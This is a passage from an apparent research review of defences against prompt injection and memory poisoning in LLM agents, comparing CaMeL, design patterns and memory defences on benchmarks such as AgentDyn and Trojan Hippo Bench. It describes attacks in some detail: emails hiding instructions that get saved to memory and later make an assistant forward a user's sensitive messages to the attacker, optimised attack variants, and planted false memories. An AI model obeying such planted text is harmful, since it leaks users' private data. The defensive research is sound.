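Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test the opposite case. It has 60 tasks, 20 each for shopping, GitHub and daily life. To finish any of them, the agent must revise its plan and follow at least one useful instruction from a third party. For example, it must enter a one-time code that a shop has just emailed before it can complete a purchase, or follow a repository's instruction to fetch the latest version after a change is rejected. The tasks also involve more applications than AgentDojo's and are longer,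 averaging 7.1 steps against 3.5.

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the twelve models tested. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3%, and the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, completed 71.7%. Two other defences that restrict the agent in advance also lowered GPT-4o's score. A tool filter, which leaves the agent only the tools the request seems to need, reduced it to 8.3%. DRIFT, which makes a plan first but allows departures that a validator approves, reduced it to 30.0%. Allowing some departures therefore recovered more than half of the undefended score, but checking new steps at run time offers a weaker guarantee than a fixed program.

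### How much does the zero prove?

Models of very different ability all scored zero, which suggests a structural obstacle, but part of the obstacle may be the test itself. Agents often stopped to ask the user to confirm an unexpected step, which counted as a failure, so Li and colleagues added an instruction to complete every task without requesting confirmation. CaMeL depends on confirmation more than an ordinary agent does, because its policies can allow an argument from an untrusted source, such as a code copied from an email, by asking the user. Li and colleagues attribute the zero to the fixed program and do not report how many tasks would have succeeded with confirmation.

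CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, so its score on a new benchmark depends partly on how well someone adapts it. Ma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AgentDyn, repeated the reported score of zero but did not rerun CaMeL on the benchmark, because that would have required extensive policies for each suite. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, because a generic substitute for its interpreter and policies would have replaced the core of the defence. An independent implementation of CaMeL on AgentDyn would therefore be valuable, particularly with newer models. Li and colleagues tested no models as recent as Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, the two that lost least on AssetOpsBench.

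There is a further reason to doubt that the design itself forces a zero. When Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDyn's tasks in the same way as AgentDojo's, they found that only 12 of the 60 leave the choice of action to outside content. Another 30 leave some details open, and 18 state everything. In 48 tasks, then, the user names the action, and the surprise lies in what the agent has to do on the way. A planner that knows how online shops behave could prepare for one of these surprises:

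```
result = checkout(cart)
if result.needs_code:
    email = fetch_latest_email()
    code = ask_reader("What is the code?", email, returns=Code)
    checkout(cart, code=code)
```

CaMeL allows such branches, and the planner can write one without seeing the verification code if it expects that the shop may ask for one. With a better model, or a tool description that mentions the verification step, CaMeL might therefore solve some of these tasks without weakening the separation.

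The other 12 tasks are harder. In one AgentDyn scenario, a user says that John has emailed about updating a GitHub repository and asks the agent to follow John's instructions. The user has deliberately let John choose the actions. Unless the planner can list everything John might plausibly ask for, the same 1/K limit applies as when it may not read a memory.

Another result from Ma and colleagues suggests that most of the loss in completed tasks comes from hiding text from the planner. Their system, ROPE, lets the agent read everything and blocks a sensitive argument when its value comes from untrusted content. On AgentDyn, it completed 43.3% of tasks with GPT-4o mini, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36.7%. Tracking where arguments come from thus preserved most of the undefended completion rate with both models. But ROPE gives up much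 of CaMeL's protection, because an attacker's text can still influence which actions the agent takes.

AgentDojo and AgentDyn describe two very different mixes of tasks. Let r be the share of an agent's tasks that need replanning, Lᵣ the loss on those tasks and L₀ the loss on the rest. The overall loss is then

r·Lᵣ + (1 − r)·L₀

The share of tasks that need replanning, r, is about 0.06 on AgentDojo and 1 on AgentDyn. If the loss on those tasks, Lᵣ, is 53 points, as it was for GPT-4o, and the loss on other tasks, L₀, is small, each increase of 10 percentage points in r adds about 5 points to the overall loss. Neither benchmark estimates r for real users, but it presumably lies between these two values. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn is best treated as giving an upper estimate of Lᵣ, because the test conditions were unfavorable to CaMeL.

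### The six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the same trade-off but do not measure it. They describe six patterns for building agents, apply them to ten imagined applications, and briefly judge the utility and security of each design. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The agent's output should also not manipulate how an agent behaves later. That condition seems to cover writing to memory, although none of the ten applications keeps a memory across sessions.

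The patterns still differ in when a model could safely read an untrusted memory. The table below shows these differences, which are inferred from each pattern's rules.

| Pattern | When a model could read an untrusted memory | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Never | Any use of the memory in choosing an action |
| Plan-then-execute | After it has fixed the list of actions | New steps and conditions |
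| Map-reduce | At any time, one entry per isolated model | Free text, and most links between entries |
| Dual LLM | At any time, but only in the quarantined reader | The planner's view of what the memory contains |
| Code-then-execute | While the program runs | Any step the program does not already contain |
| Context-minimization | For one step, after which the software removes it | Details that later steps might need |

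In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never receives the result. A customer service chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to the last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that an assistant that organises files would mostly lose the ability to search by meaning under this pattern, and that most of the work would fall to whoever designs the commands. Software could still show a stored memory to the user or insert it into a template, but the memory could not affect which command the model chose.

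Under **plan-then-execute**, an agent could commit to booking a flight, then read that the user prefers the aisle and fill in the seat. But it would read the lesson about the travel desk too late to act on it. Reading the memory directly also lets the memory influence every argument in the plan. Even a short list of harmless-looking actions is not always safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still find sensitive ones and copy them to a public drive.

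**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model with no dangerous tools. If another model with tools will receive the results, each answer must take a restricted form, such as yes or no. In one case study, a product recommender separately turns each customer review into fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use" before combining the results, so a malicious review can distort only its own entry.

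This pattern suits preferences that recur across many records. A separate model could read each airline confirmation and return "aisle", "window" or "other", and ordinary software could count the answers. A hostile email would add only one to the count, although an attacker who can send many emails could add many. The result is one of three words, so a planner could read it without being exposed to free text. However, somebody must think of the categories first, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note the same burden for users of the product recommender. A lesson from a failed booking is unlikely to fit a category prepared in advance.

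In the Dual LLM pattern, the loss depends on how much of the quarantined reader's answer may reach the planner. The restriction is severe in the safest design from the software engineering case study, where the reader converts third-party code and documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The coding agent receives no explanations in ordinary language and no examples. Lessons from earlier bug fixes consist largely of such explanations, so the conversion would remove most of their content.

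CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern. Memories can fill arguments and select branches while the program runs. The AssetOpsBench failures are examples of what the agent loses.

**Context-minimization** addresses a different threat, an injection in the user's own prompt. A chatbot might turn a customer's request into a database query, then delete the request before writing an answer so the request cannot influence the answer's wording. In a medical version, the answer ignores anything the patient said that is not in the summary of symptoms. Software could likewise delete a memory after one step. But the model has already read the memory when it chooses that step, so the pattern does not satisfy the strict rule for a privileged planner. It only limits how long a bad memory can influence a task.

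### The SQL agent and the email assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach opposite judgements about much the same restriction in two of their case studies. The first concerns an agent that answers questions from databases, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. Without restrictions, the agent writes a query, looks at the result, and keeps revising its queries and analysis code until it can answer. The safer design stops the model from seeing what the database returns. They conclude that this removes the feedback loop, because the agent can no longer judge whether the data answer the question. It can still write a single query, then analyse and plot the result with code.

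The second is an assistant for email and calendars. The paper considers it very unlikely that the choice or order of this assistant's actions should depend on untrusted data, so a fixed plan would lose nothing in most uses, provided it is flexible enough. One example comes close to personalization. A user asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a vacation, and the assistant identifies them by the frequency of recent meetings or emails, then writes to each of them. The request doesn't say who the collaborators are or how many there are, but this plan is the same whoever they are. An attacker who sends enough calendar invitations might get onto the list, but could not make the assistant do anything except announce the vacation.

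These judgements are plausible for the examples given. The database agent needs to read results to work out how to solve the problem, whereas the email assistant's method is already settled and only particular facts are missing. Among memories, a stored fact about who the user works with resembles the email case, but notes on which queries failed last time, and why, are useful only to the component that decides what to try next.

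AgentDyn casts some doubt on the optimistic view of email. In one of its daily-life tasks, a message asks the user to share a meeting summary with a colleague and schedule another event, and the agent is supposed to do both. The agent's choice of actions then depends on untrusted data, as the user intends. Finding out whether such requests are rare would require data on how people use assistants. Ma and colleagues put 6 of the 20 daily-life tasks in the group where outside content determines the action, but researchers wrote those tasks to be difficult, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary inboxes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not give a count.

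### What carries over to memory

None of these evaluations includes memory across sessions. AgentDojo and AgentDyn start each task with no record of earlier ones, the AssetOpsBench runs did not test memory, and the ten case studies do not describe it. The results therefore do not show how much an agent loses when its planner cannot read untrusted memories, though they do support some narrower inferences.

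The first concerns agents without memory. CaMeL still lowers their scores on ordinary tasks, by amounts ranging from 7 points in the DeepMind paper to an average of 36 in the rerun on small models. A developer who adds memory to such an agent starts from the lower score. The loss from withholding memories can't simply be added to CaMeL's, because the same task can fail for both reasons. For example, if a policy already blocks a booking, the task fails whether or not the planner has the lesson about the travel desk.

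Memories that supply arguments to tool calls should behave much like the meeting notes or bank records in AgentDojo, because the planner searches the memory store through a tool call whose results it cannot see. The good scores on the travel tasks suggest that a capable model can work around hidden data in some settings, but the poor scores on the Slack tasks suggest that it can fail even when the user has named the action.

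Memories that add steps are more like the AgentDyn tasks, but they differ in timing. In AgentDyn, the shop's demand for a code appears only when the agent tries to check out, so the planner could not have read it beforehand even if it were trusted. A memory exists before the task begins, so a planner allowed to read it could include the extra step from the start and would not need to replan. The AgentDyn result therefore reflects both information that arrives late and information that the planner may not see, but only the second problem applies to a stored memory. Making the memory trustworthy enough for the planner to read would remove the loss while keeping the plan fixed.

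This also means that readable memories could help a CaMeL agent more than an ordinary one. Suppose both agents attempt the London booking without the lesson from the last failure. The ordinary agent calls the booking tool, reads that the airline requires an approval number, contacts the travel desk and tries again. It wastes a step but may well succeed. The CaMeL agent fails unless its program already contains a branch for this problem. If they could read the lesson, either agent could succeed on the first attempt.

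A planner of this kind is therefore likely to have a lower success rate without memory, which is b in the formula for the loss from removing memory, d × (s − b). Studies that switch memory off in ordinary agents could then understate how much a CaMeL agent loses under the strict rule on tasks that depend on lessons. The size of this effect is uncertain, because CaMeL agents also fail for other reasons, which may lower the success rate with memory, s, too.

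The strict rule makes the problem recur. An agent that fails at the shop's checkout could record that the shop emails a code, and the planner could use this note to include the missing branch next time. But the information came from the shop's page, so the note carries the label U and the planner may not read it. Unless the user or the developer supplies the same information, the planner makes its second attempt with the same information as its first. None of these studies ran a task twice with a memory in between, which would directly measure how much this matters.

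## How much do agents lose when untrusted memories are withheld?

Some memory defences refuse to save untrusted information, delete it later, or rank it so low that the agent never retrieves it. Tests of these defences give a better estimate of what agents lose than CaMeL's scores do, because the test tasks depend on earlier sessions. The most detailed results come from Trojan Hippo Bench, where Das and colleagues measured how well four defences stop an attack and which kinds of task the agent can no longer do under each one.

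### A delayed attack on an email assistant

The benchmark simulates an assistant that reads, searches, sends and forwards email. The attacker can only send the user an email, which hides an instruction, such as one to forward any message in which the user discusses tax. If the assistant saves the instruction to memory, nothing visible happens until the user mentions tax in a later session. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful only if all the personal details in that message reach the attacker.

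The attacks covered five topics: finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. For each topic, a search program wrote variants of the attack email, tried them on the assistant and refined the most promising ones for up to 40 rounds. It repeated this for every combination of memory system and defence, so the emails were tailored to each defence. The best email was then tested on four new cases per topic, or 20 per combination, so each success adds 5 percentage points to the attack success rate.

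The four memory systems represent common designs:

- **Sliding window:** the whole conversation history stays in the model's context, and the oldest text drops out when space runs short.
- **Retrieval:** the software cuts past user and assistant messages into chunks of 512 characters and adds the eight most similar to the user's current message.
- **Explicit memory:** the assistant keeps a list of things the user asked it to remember and sees the whole list at every turn.
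- **Mem0:** in this widely used open-source framework, a second model condenses each turn into short facts and reconciles them with older ones.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tests against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against GPT-5 mini it succeeded in 15% with explicit memory, 60% with the sliding window, 80% with retrieval and 85% with Mem0.

Two of the defences control what enters memory. One stores only the user's messages, because the assistant's replies may repeat parts of the email, which is how the attacker's text usually gets into memory. The other saves nothing from the time the assistant opens or searches the inbox until the next session.

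A third defence limits each memory to 80 characters. This tends to separate the attacker's trigger ("when the user discusses tax") from the instruction it triggers, but a short enough attack can still fit in one memory.

The last defence lets the assistant store and read everything but restricts sending. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. Any memory saved in a tainted session is also tainted, and the software blocks all outgoing email from that session. The attack cannot work because its instruction was saved after the assistant read the inbox, so retrieving it taints the session and the software blocks the email.

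### Which tasks each defence breaks

Das and colleagues measured utility on seven kinds of task, which differ in what the assistant must remember, whether it reads the inbox, and whether it sends anything. Their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the retrieval system follow.

| Defence | Arithmetic mean of utility | Harmonic mean of utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 85% |
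| Store only user messages | 89 | 70 | 5% |
| Store nothing after an inbox read | 71 | 0 | 5% |
| Block sending from tainted sessions | 71 | 0 | 0% |

The 5% in two rows is one successful attack in 20 tests, although both defences should have kept the attacker's text out of memory.

The two means summarise the same seven success rates, u₁ to u₇:

arithmetic mean = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₇) / 7

harmonic mean = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

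The harmonic mean gives far more weight to low scores than the arithmetic mean does, and it is zero if any of the seven rates is zero. For example, storing only user messages reduced the assistant's success rate at recalling its own earlier suggestions, such as a study plan, from 95% to 25%. If the other six kinds of task stayed at 100%, the arithmetic mean is 625/7, or about 89%, and the harmonic mean is 7/(6/100 + 1/25), or 70%, which both match the published figures.

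Limiting memories to 80 characters gave the same arithmetic mean as storing only user messages, 89, but its harmonic mean was 88. The character limit caused small losses on several kinds of task, while nearly all the loss from storing only user messages came from one kind. A user who often returns to the assistant's suggestions would notice a large difference between the two defences, despite their equal averages.

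The 71/0 results are consistent with agents losing all tasks of two kinds and almost none of the other five. The table below shows where the losses occurred.

| Kind of task | Store only user messages | Store nothing after an inbox read | Block sending from tainted sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | kept | kept | kept |
| Recall over a long memory | kept | kept | kept |
| Use memory along with email tools | kept | kept | kept |
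| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 25% | kept | kept |
| Recall something from a session that read the inbox | kept | 0% | kept |
| Use such a memory in an email | kept | 0% | 0% |
| Send an email after reading untrusted text | kept | kept | 0% |

The same two defences had a harmonic mean of zero with every memory system when Jiang and colleagues reran the benchmark on four other models.

A harmonic mean of zero shows that at least one of the seven kinds of task failed completely, but not how many did. The arithmetic mean can obscure such a failure, because losing one kind entirely lowers it by at most 14 points. The drop is even smaller when a benchmark contains few tasks of that kind, as with the six in AgentDojo that need replanning.

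Both means also give the seven kinds equal weight, but how common each kind is varies by user. If only 2% of someone's requests involve sending an email from a tainted session, an agent that blocks those emails loses 2 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise in a benchmark. If half of the requests do, it loses 50. Das and colleagues calculate weighted averages for three assumed patterns of use, because there are no public data on how people use email assistants with memory.

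### Dropping the assistant's text can help

With Gemini and Mem0, results improved on several kinds of task when the system stored only user messages. Das and colleagues suggest that the assistant's replies had cluttered the memory. This is plausible, because a user's own statement can be harder to find among many of the assistant's paraphrases.

The size of the gain is doubtful, though. The paper reports an improvement of 42 points on each of two kinds of task, or 84 points in total. But the undefended average for Gemini with Mem0 was already 94 across seven kinds of task, which left room for only about 42 points of improvement across all seven combined.

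### What the lost memories contained

When the assistant stored nothing after reading the inbox, it failed every task that relied on a memory from such a session. It completed nearly all the same tasks when it stored only the user's messages, so the information it needed must have been in those messages. The stricter defence discarded that information because the assistant had also read some email in the session.

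A system that labelled each message separately could mark those memories as trusted, so a privileged planner could read them under the strict rule. It could probably also read the assistant's earlier suggestions, which must have been made before the assistant read any email because they survived the ban on storing anything after an inbox read. The fall from 99 to 71 therefore results from labelling whole sessions, and finer labels might avoid most of it.

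The benchmark therefore also provides little evidence about memories whose content actually comes from an email, such as a supplier's delivery terms or a colleague's new address. Finer labels would not help with those memories.

None of the four defences resembles a planner that works without seeing untrusted text. Three change what enters memory, so no part of the agent can use whatever is missing. In a Dual LLM agent, the quarantined reader could still search the full store and display an answer. The fourth defence lets the model read every memory and then blocks outgoing email, even if the user typed the recipient's address and the text. A policy that checked each argument, as FIDES does, could allow some of those emails.

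In other respects the benchmark may understate the loss. Within a session, the assistant reads email freely and can change its plan in response, which a CaMeL agent cannot do. The seven kinds of task also do not separate out memories that add a step to a plan, like the lesson about the travel desk. The results are best read as evidence of how crude rules about storage and sending affect an ordinary agent.

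### Removing whole records of permissions

A second study, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), tests memories that directly determine whether the agent acts. In these cases, an agent's memory makes an action look permitted when nobody with the authority to permit it has done so. The mistakes arise as a model updates its notes, without any attacker.

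The EAL-Bench benchmark covers procurement, cybersecurity and finance. One model, the writer, reads a company's messages in batches. After each batch, it updates a memory of who may do what, without access to earlier messages. Another model, the executor, receives only the finished memory and a request, and must act, seek authorization or decline. Requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount or category, so that one is permitted and the other is not.

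In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limits the permission to lunches. An entry in the company's purchasing software then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer copies that category into the permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

To prevent this, Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that keeps a record only if every message it cites comes from someone entitled to grant permission. The filter works much like the rule T ⊔ U = U applied to whole records. If the caterer's record cites the purchasing software, the filter deletes the record, and the buyer can no longer order the lunches that the approver allowed.

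The table gives the results for memories updated batch by batch, averaged over seven writers and two executors.

| Domain | Permitted requests carried out, without and with the filter | Forbidden requests carried out, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 96.2% → 12.8% | 26.7% → 7.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 88.4% → 88.4% | 10.5% → 10.5% |
| Finance | 98.8% → 28.0% | 45.8% → 1.2% |
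| All requests | 93.1% → 53.2% | 23.5% → 7.3% |

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for the claim that withholding whole records can cost "up to 40 points of authorized use". Li, Kang and colleagues saw a larger drop in their own tests of another strict system, TMA-NM. With one model, the agent later honoured 9.6% of users' requests to remember something, down from 75.9%.

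The 40-point loss, from 93.1% to 53.2%, is an average over all requests. Procurement lost 83 points and finance 71, while cybersecurity lost nothing because its records cited no source that the filter would reject. Cybersecurity supplies 64 of the 132 pairs of requests, which pulls the average down. The average loss across the other two domains was about 77 points.

This test is closer to a planner under the strict rule than anything in Trojan Hippo Bench, because the executor chooses its action from the filtered memory alone. It shows that an agent can lose a great deal under that rule when trusted and untrusted statements share a record. The agent may still complete the task after losing an action, because the executor can seek authorization and a person could then give it, though this causes an interruption.

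The loss also depends heavily on how the writer builds the memory. In an earlier comparison, half of the memories came from writers that had read the full history in one pass, and the filter reduced permitted actions by 22 points, from 95.5% to 73.8%. If the memories updated in batches lost about 40 points there as well, those written in one pass would have lost only about 4. A writer that sees all the messages together seems more likely to cite the approver alone, in which case the filter keeps the record.

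Cerruti and colleagues also tried a design in which the writer only extracted new grants and revocations, and ordinary software applied them to the current list of permissions. Forbidden actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but permitted actions also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%, mostly because the writer missed some grants.

Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three batches worked better. It reduced forbidden actions to 4.9% and raised permitted ones to 95.2%, but the writer read between 1.2 and 3 times as much text. The benefit depends on when the rebuild happens. In a small procurement test, the agent carried out 2.5% of forbidden requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two more batches followed the rebuild.

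Rebuilding avoids the filter's losses because the writer may read everything, including the colleagues' messages and software entries that the filter treats as untrusted. It also corrects accidental confusion about who said what. However, an attacker's message would still reach the writer, so rebuilding would not satisfy the strict rule.

### Ranking untrusted memories lower

A less strict approach keeps every memory but makes trusted ones easier to retrieve. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, each with a history of about 250 exchanges, and added three false memories per question. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the true 20. The false memories made up only 1.2% of the store and contained no instructions, but accuracy fell from 85.0%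 to 30.0%.

A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false memories. Separating the planner from untrusted text would not have helped either, because a quarantined reader would still retrieve the false statement and report it to the user.

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

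where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × wₜ/wₛ. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, that margin is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the default protected almost nothing.

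Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.46 or more now outranks any untrusted one. The model receives only the top 15 memories, and a long history about one user easily contains 15 trusted memories that meet this threshold. When it does, a rule meant only to favor trusted memories excludes every untrusted one.

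The effect of the ban depended on which memories were untrusted:

| What the store contained | Accuracy with trust ignored | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories, with everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories, plus harmless untrusted text that no answer needed | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the evidence for every answer untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

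In the last row, the model received none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The defence did more damage there, with no attack under way, than the attack had done. The middle row makes the defence look better than it is, because removing the harmless text also removed distractions.

The last row is an extreme case, but Karunanidhi argues that the loss grows in proportion to the share of questions whose evidence is untrusted. On his figures, each 10% increase in that share, measured as a percentage of all questions, would add about 8 points to the loss. He did not measure the share for real users, and the results come from one memory system and one embedding model, the component that computes similarity. He proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories, so that they neither crowd out the others nor disappear, but he has not tested this.

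These figures apply to an agent in which no model sees the excluded memories. A Dual LLM agent could avoid much of the loss on simple questions by letting its quarantined reader search without the trust weight.

### Rejecting true corrections

Withholding a memory does more harm when that memory would have corrected an older one. Singh (2026) measured this in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* with a system called Nous. For each fact, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a probability for every candidate value and updates it when a new report arrives. Each report has a reliability, r, between 0 and 1. The channel a report arrives through sets an upper limit on r, because an attacker can easily sound confident. The report's wording can lower r below that limit. When Nous judged by wording alone, it gave false reports with phrases such as "Confirmed" and "verified" an average reliability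 of 0.96.

The limit worked against floods of false reports. Four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The attack never succeeded, whereas 50 false reports always overturned the fact in three simpler kinds of memory. The protection held at limits up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

The update rule explains the threshold. Suppose that there are two candidate values, an old one and a new one. Each report of the new value multiplies the odds in its favour by

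r / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the report doesn't change the agent's confidence in the new value. If r is 0.3, each report multiplies the odds of the new value by 0.43, so the agent becomes less confident in it. Starting from even odds, three such reports lower the new value's probability to about 7%.

The same arithmetic applies to true reports. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, Nous gave the current value in 54% of cases, down from 100%. The share was 88% for the mildest type of case and 21% for the type with the most conflicting reports. In a separate demonstration with a coding assistant, Nous gave a wrong answer after a true correction from a low-trust channel, while a memory that kept every statement led to the right answer.

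Singh wrote the test cases and assigned the channels' limits by hand, so the 54% is not an estimate of how often a real assistant would be wrong. Some of the damage is specific to Nous, which treats a distrusted report as evidence against what it states. Another system could give such reports no weight.

A planner that cannot read memories from untrusted sources will keep using an outdated value when the correction comes from one of those sources. Suppose a user once typed that invoices go to Dana for approval, and Dana's team later emails to say that Lee has taken over. The planner can read the user's statement but not the email, so it continues to send invoices to Dana. If it had no memory on the subject, it might ask whom to send them to, but the old instruction gives it no reason to ask.

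## Can users write the memories that matter?

The user in the invoice example could correct the agent by typing "Lee approves invoices now." The planner could read that sentence and would send the next invoice to Lee.

This suggests that simply having users write the memories that steer the agent could recover much of the lost competence. A user-authored memory is one the user typed, rather than one the agent inferred or copied from a source. It carries the label T, so the strict rule lets the planner read it. The memories that add steps or conditions to a plan are mostly standing instructions and preferences, which are short and which the user knows best. The three memories behind the London booking would fit in three lines: "I like the aisle", "Ask me before you book anything non-refundable", and "Get an approval number from the travel desk first".

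Lines that users write themselves can be very effective. On MemPABench, a benchmark of users' preferences about how an agent should help them, putting the correct setting in the prompt, which a user could have typed, roughly doubled the share of correct choices.

Some people already write instructions like these. Coding agents read an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found such files in 26.3% of them. Nearly all of the repositories with these files had at least one rule for the agent. More than half had a rule tied to a particular moment in the work, and a similar share had a rule with an exception, so developers do write down steps and conditions.

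### Who writes memories today

Users of general assistants rarely ask them to save memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, most of them in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. Forty of the 65 people had never asked for a memory.

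*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) repeated the exercise with 7,051 memories from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Its search, which covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, found a request behind 4.64% of the memories.

These figures do not measure the share of memories that users could have written. A keyword search can miss "from now on, answer in French", and it counts "remember the settings in this document" even though the user asked for that memory without writing its content. Both audits also cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, not the newer system that keeps updating a broader summary.

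An unrequested memory can still repeat what the user said. Dash and colleagues had a model judge how well each user's history supported each memory. It rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. In roughly three quarters of cases, the user had apparently already typed the content, and ChatGPT only had to select and rephrase it. The true share may be lower, because the history shown to the judge included earlier memories as well as the user's messages.

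A memory system built for the strict rule could save the user's own sentences instead of paraphrasing them, which could raise the share of user-authored memories far above 4% without extra work for the user. But the component that picks the sentences would have to read only the user's messages. If it also read email, an attacker could influence which sentences it kept and, for example, get it to save a remark that made sense only on the day the user typed it.

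### Preferences that users do not state

Saving the user's sentences helps only if the user has stated the preference. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes explicit preferences as highly informative but typically sparse, which is why many systems infer preferences from behaviour.

Some small studies suggest why user-written memories are sparse. The 12 daily users in *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) described their most frequent corrections, and one recalled retyping the same constraints because the answers kept drifting. People often state what they want as a correction to the answer in front of them. *Promptile* (2026) analysed 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that not every prompt contained a preference worth reusing, and that the preferences depended heavily on context. It is impossible to tell from the words alone whether "make it shorter"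 expresses a lasting taste or a reaction to one long answer.

Some users may not have known they could write memories. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 users were unaware that ChatGPT was using memory, though more people have probably noticed the feature since.

Other preferences are hard to put into words. *Drift* (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo people's descriptions of themselves and of what they wanted from a language model, then had it predict each person's preferences. It was right about 57% of the time, which is little better than chance if each prediction was between two answers. The test was not thorough, according to the paper, and a stronger model might predict better from the same descriptions.

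A developer could ask users for their preferences. A questionnaire that covered every MemPABench setting, for both work and personal life, would have 28 questions. Many would be about situations the user has not yet faced, and some answers would change within months. The large gain on MemPABench came from a prompt that gave the agent only the setting it needed. An agent given all 28 answers might apply a work preference to a personal task, as agents with the memory file did.

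### Earlier suggestions and facts from email

When a user types "keep the study plan you suggested", the message doesn't contain the plan. This is why the assistant in Trojan Hippo Bench lost most of its ability to recall its own suggestions when it stored only user messages. The user could copy the plan into memory by hand, but this is unnecessary if the assistant read only trusted text. If the assistant drew on web pages, copying the plan would change its label from U to T without making the content any safer.

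A user can easily type in one fact from their correspondence, but there are many such facts. Much of an assistant's value comes from reading what the user has no time to read, and a user who must find and retype each useful fact has already done much of that work. The user also has to recognise that a fact will be useful before the agent needs it.

Most facts from untrusted sources, like a new address or a delivery date, only fill tool arguments. The exceptions are facts that change a procedure. If a supplier emails to say that every invoice now needs a purchase order number, the agent has to add a step. The user can type that rule in a few seconds, but only after noticing the email.

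### Lessons written by people and by models

The main evidence on lessons from past tasks concerns skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task seems to call for them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity, with and without human-written skills. The skills had to give guidance for a class of problems without giving away the answer to the task. Across 18 combinations of a model and agent software, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

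On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills before a fresh session attempted the task. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later ran 83 SkillsBench tasks and added skills that a model revised after studying attempts at the task. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Written by people | Written by a model before any attempt | Revised by a model after attempts |
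|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 | not tested |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 | not tested |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 | not tested |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna (Tao and colleagues) | 45.5 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 60.7 |

Skills that models wrote in advance did worse than no skills at all. However, the researchers told the model not to solve the task, so it had no attempt to learn from. This makes the result a poor test of learning from experience, and weaker support for user-authored memory than it first appears. *SkillGenBench* (2026) makes the related point that the model wrote each skill for a task it had already seen and used it immediately, instead of building a library for later tasks.

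Li and colleagues also audited a sample of 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent showed no sign of having noticed the generated skills. In another case, a generated skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The result also varies with the set-up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in the benchmark's first version, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points, while human-written ones raised it by 16.2, about as much as in the latest version.

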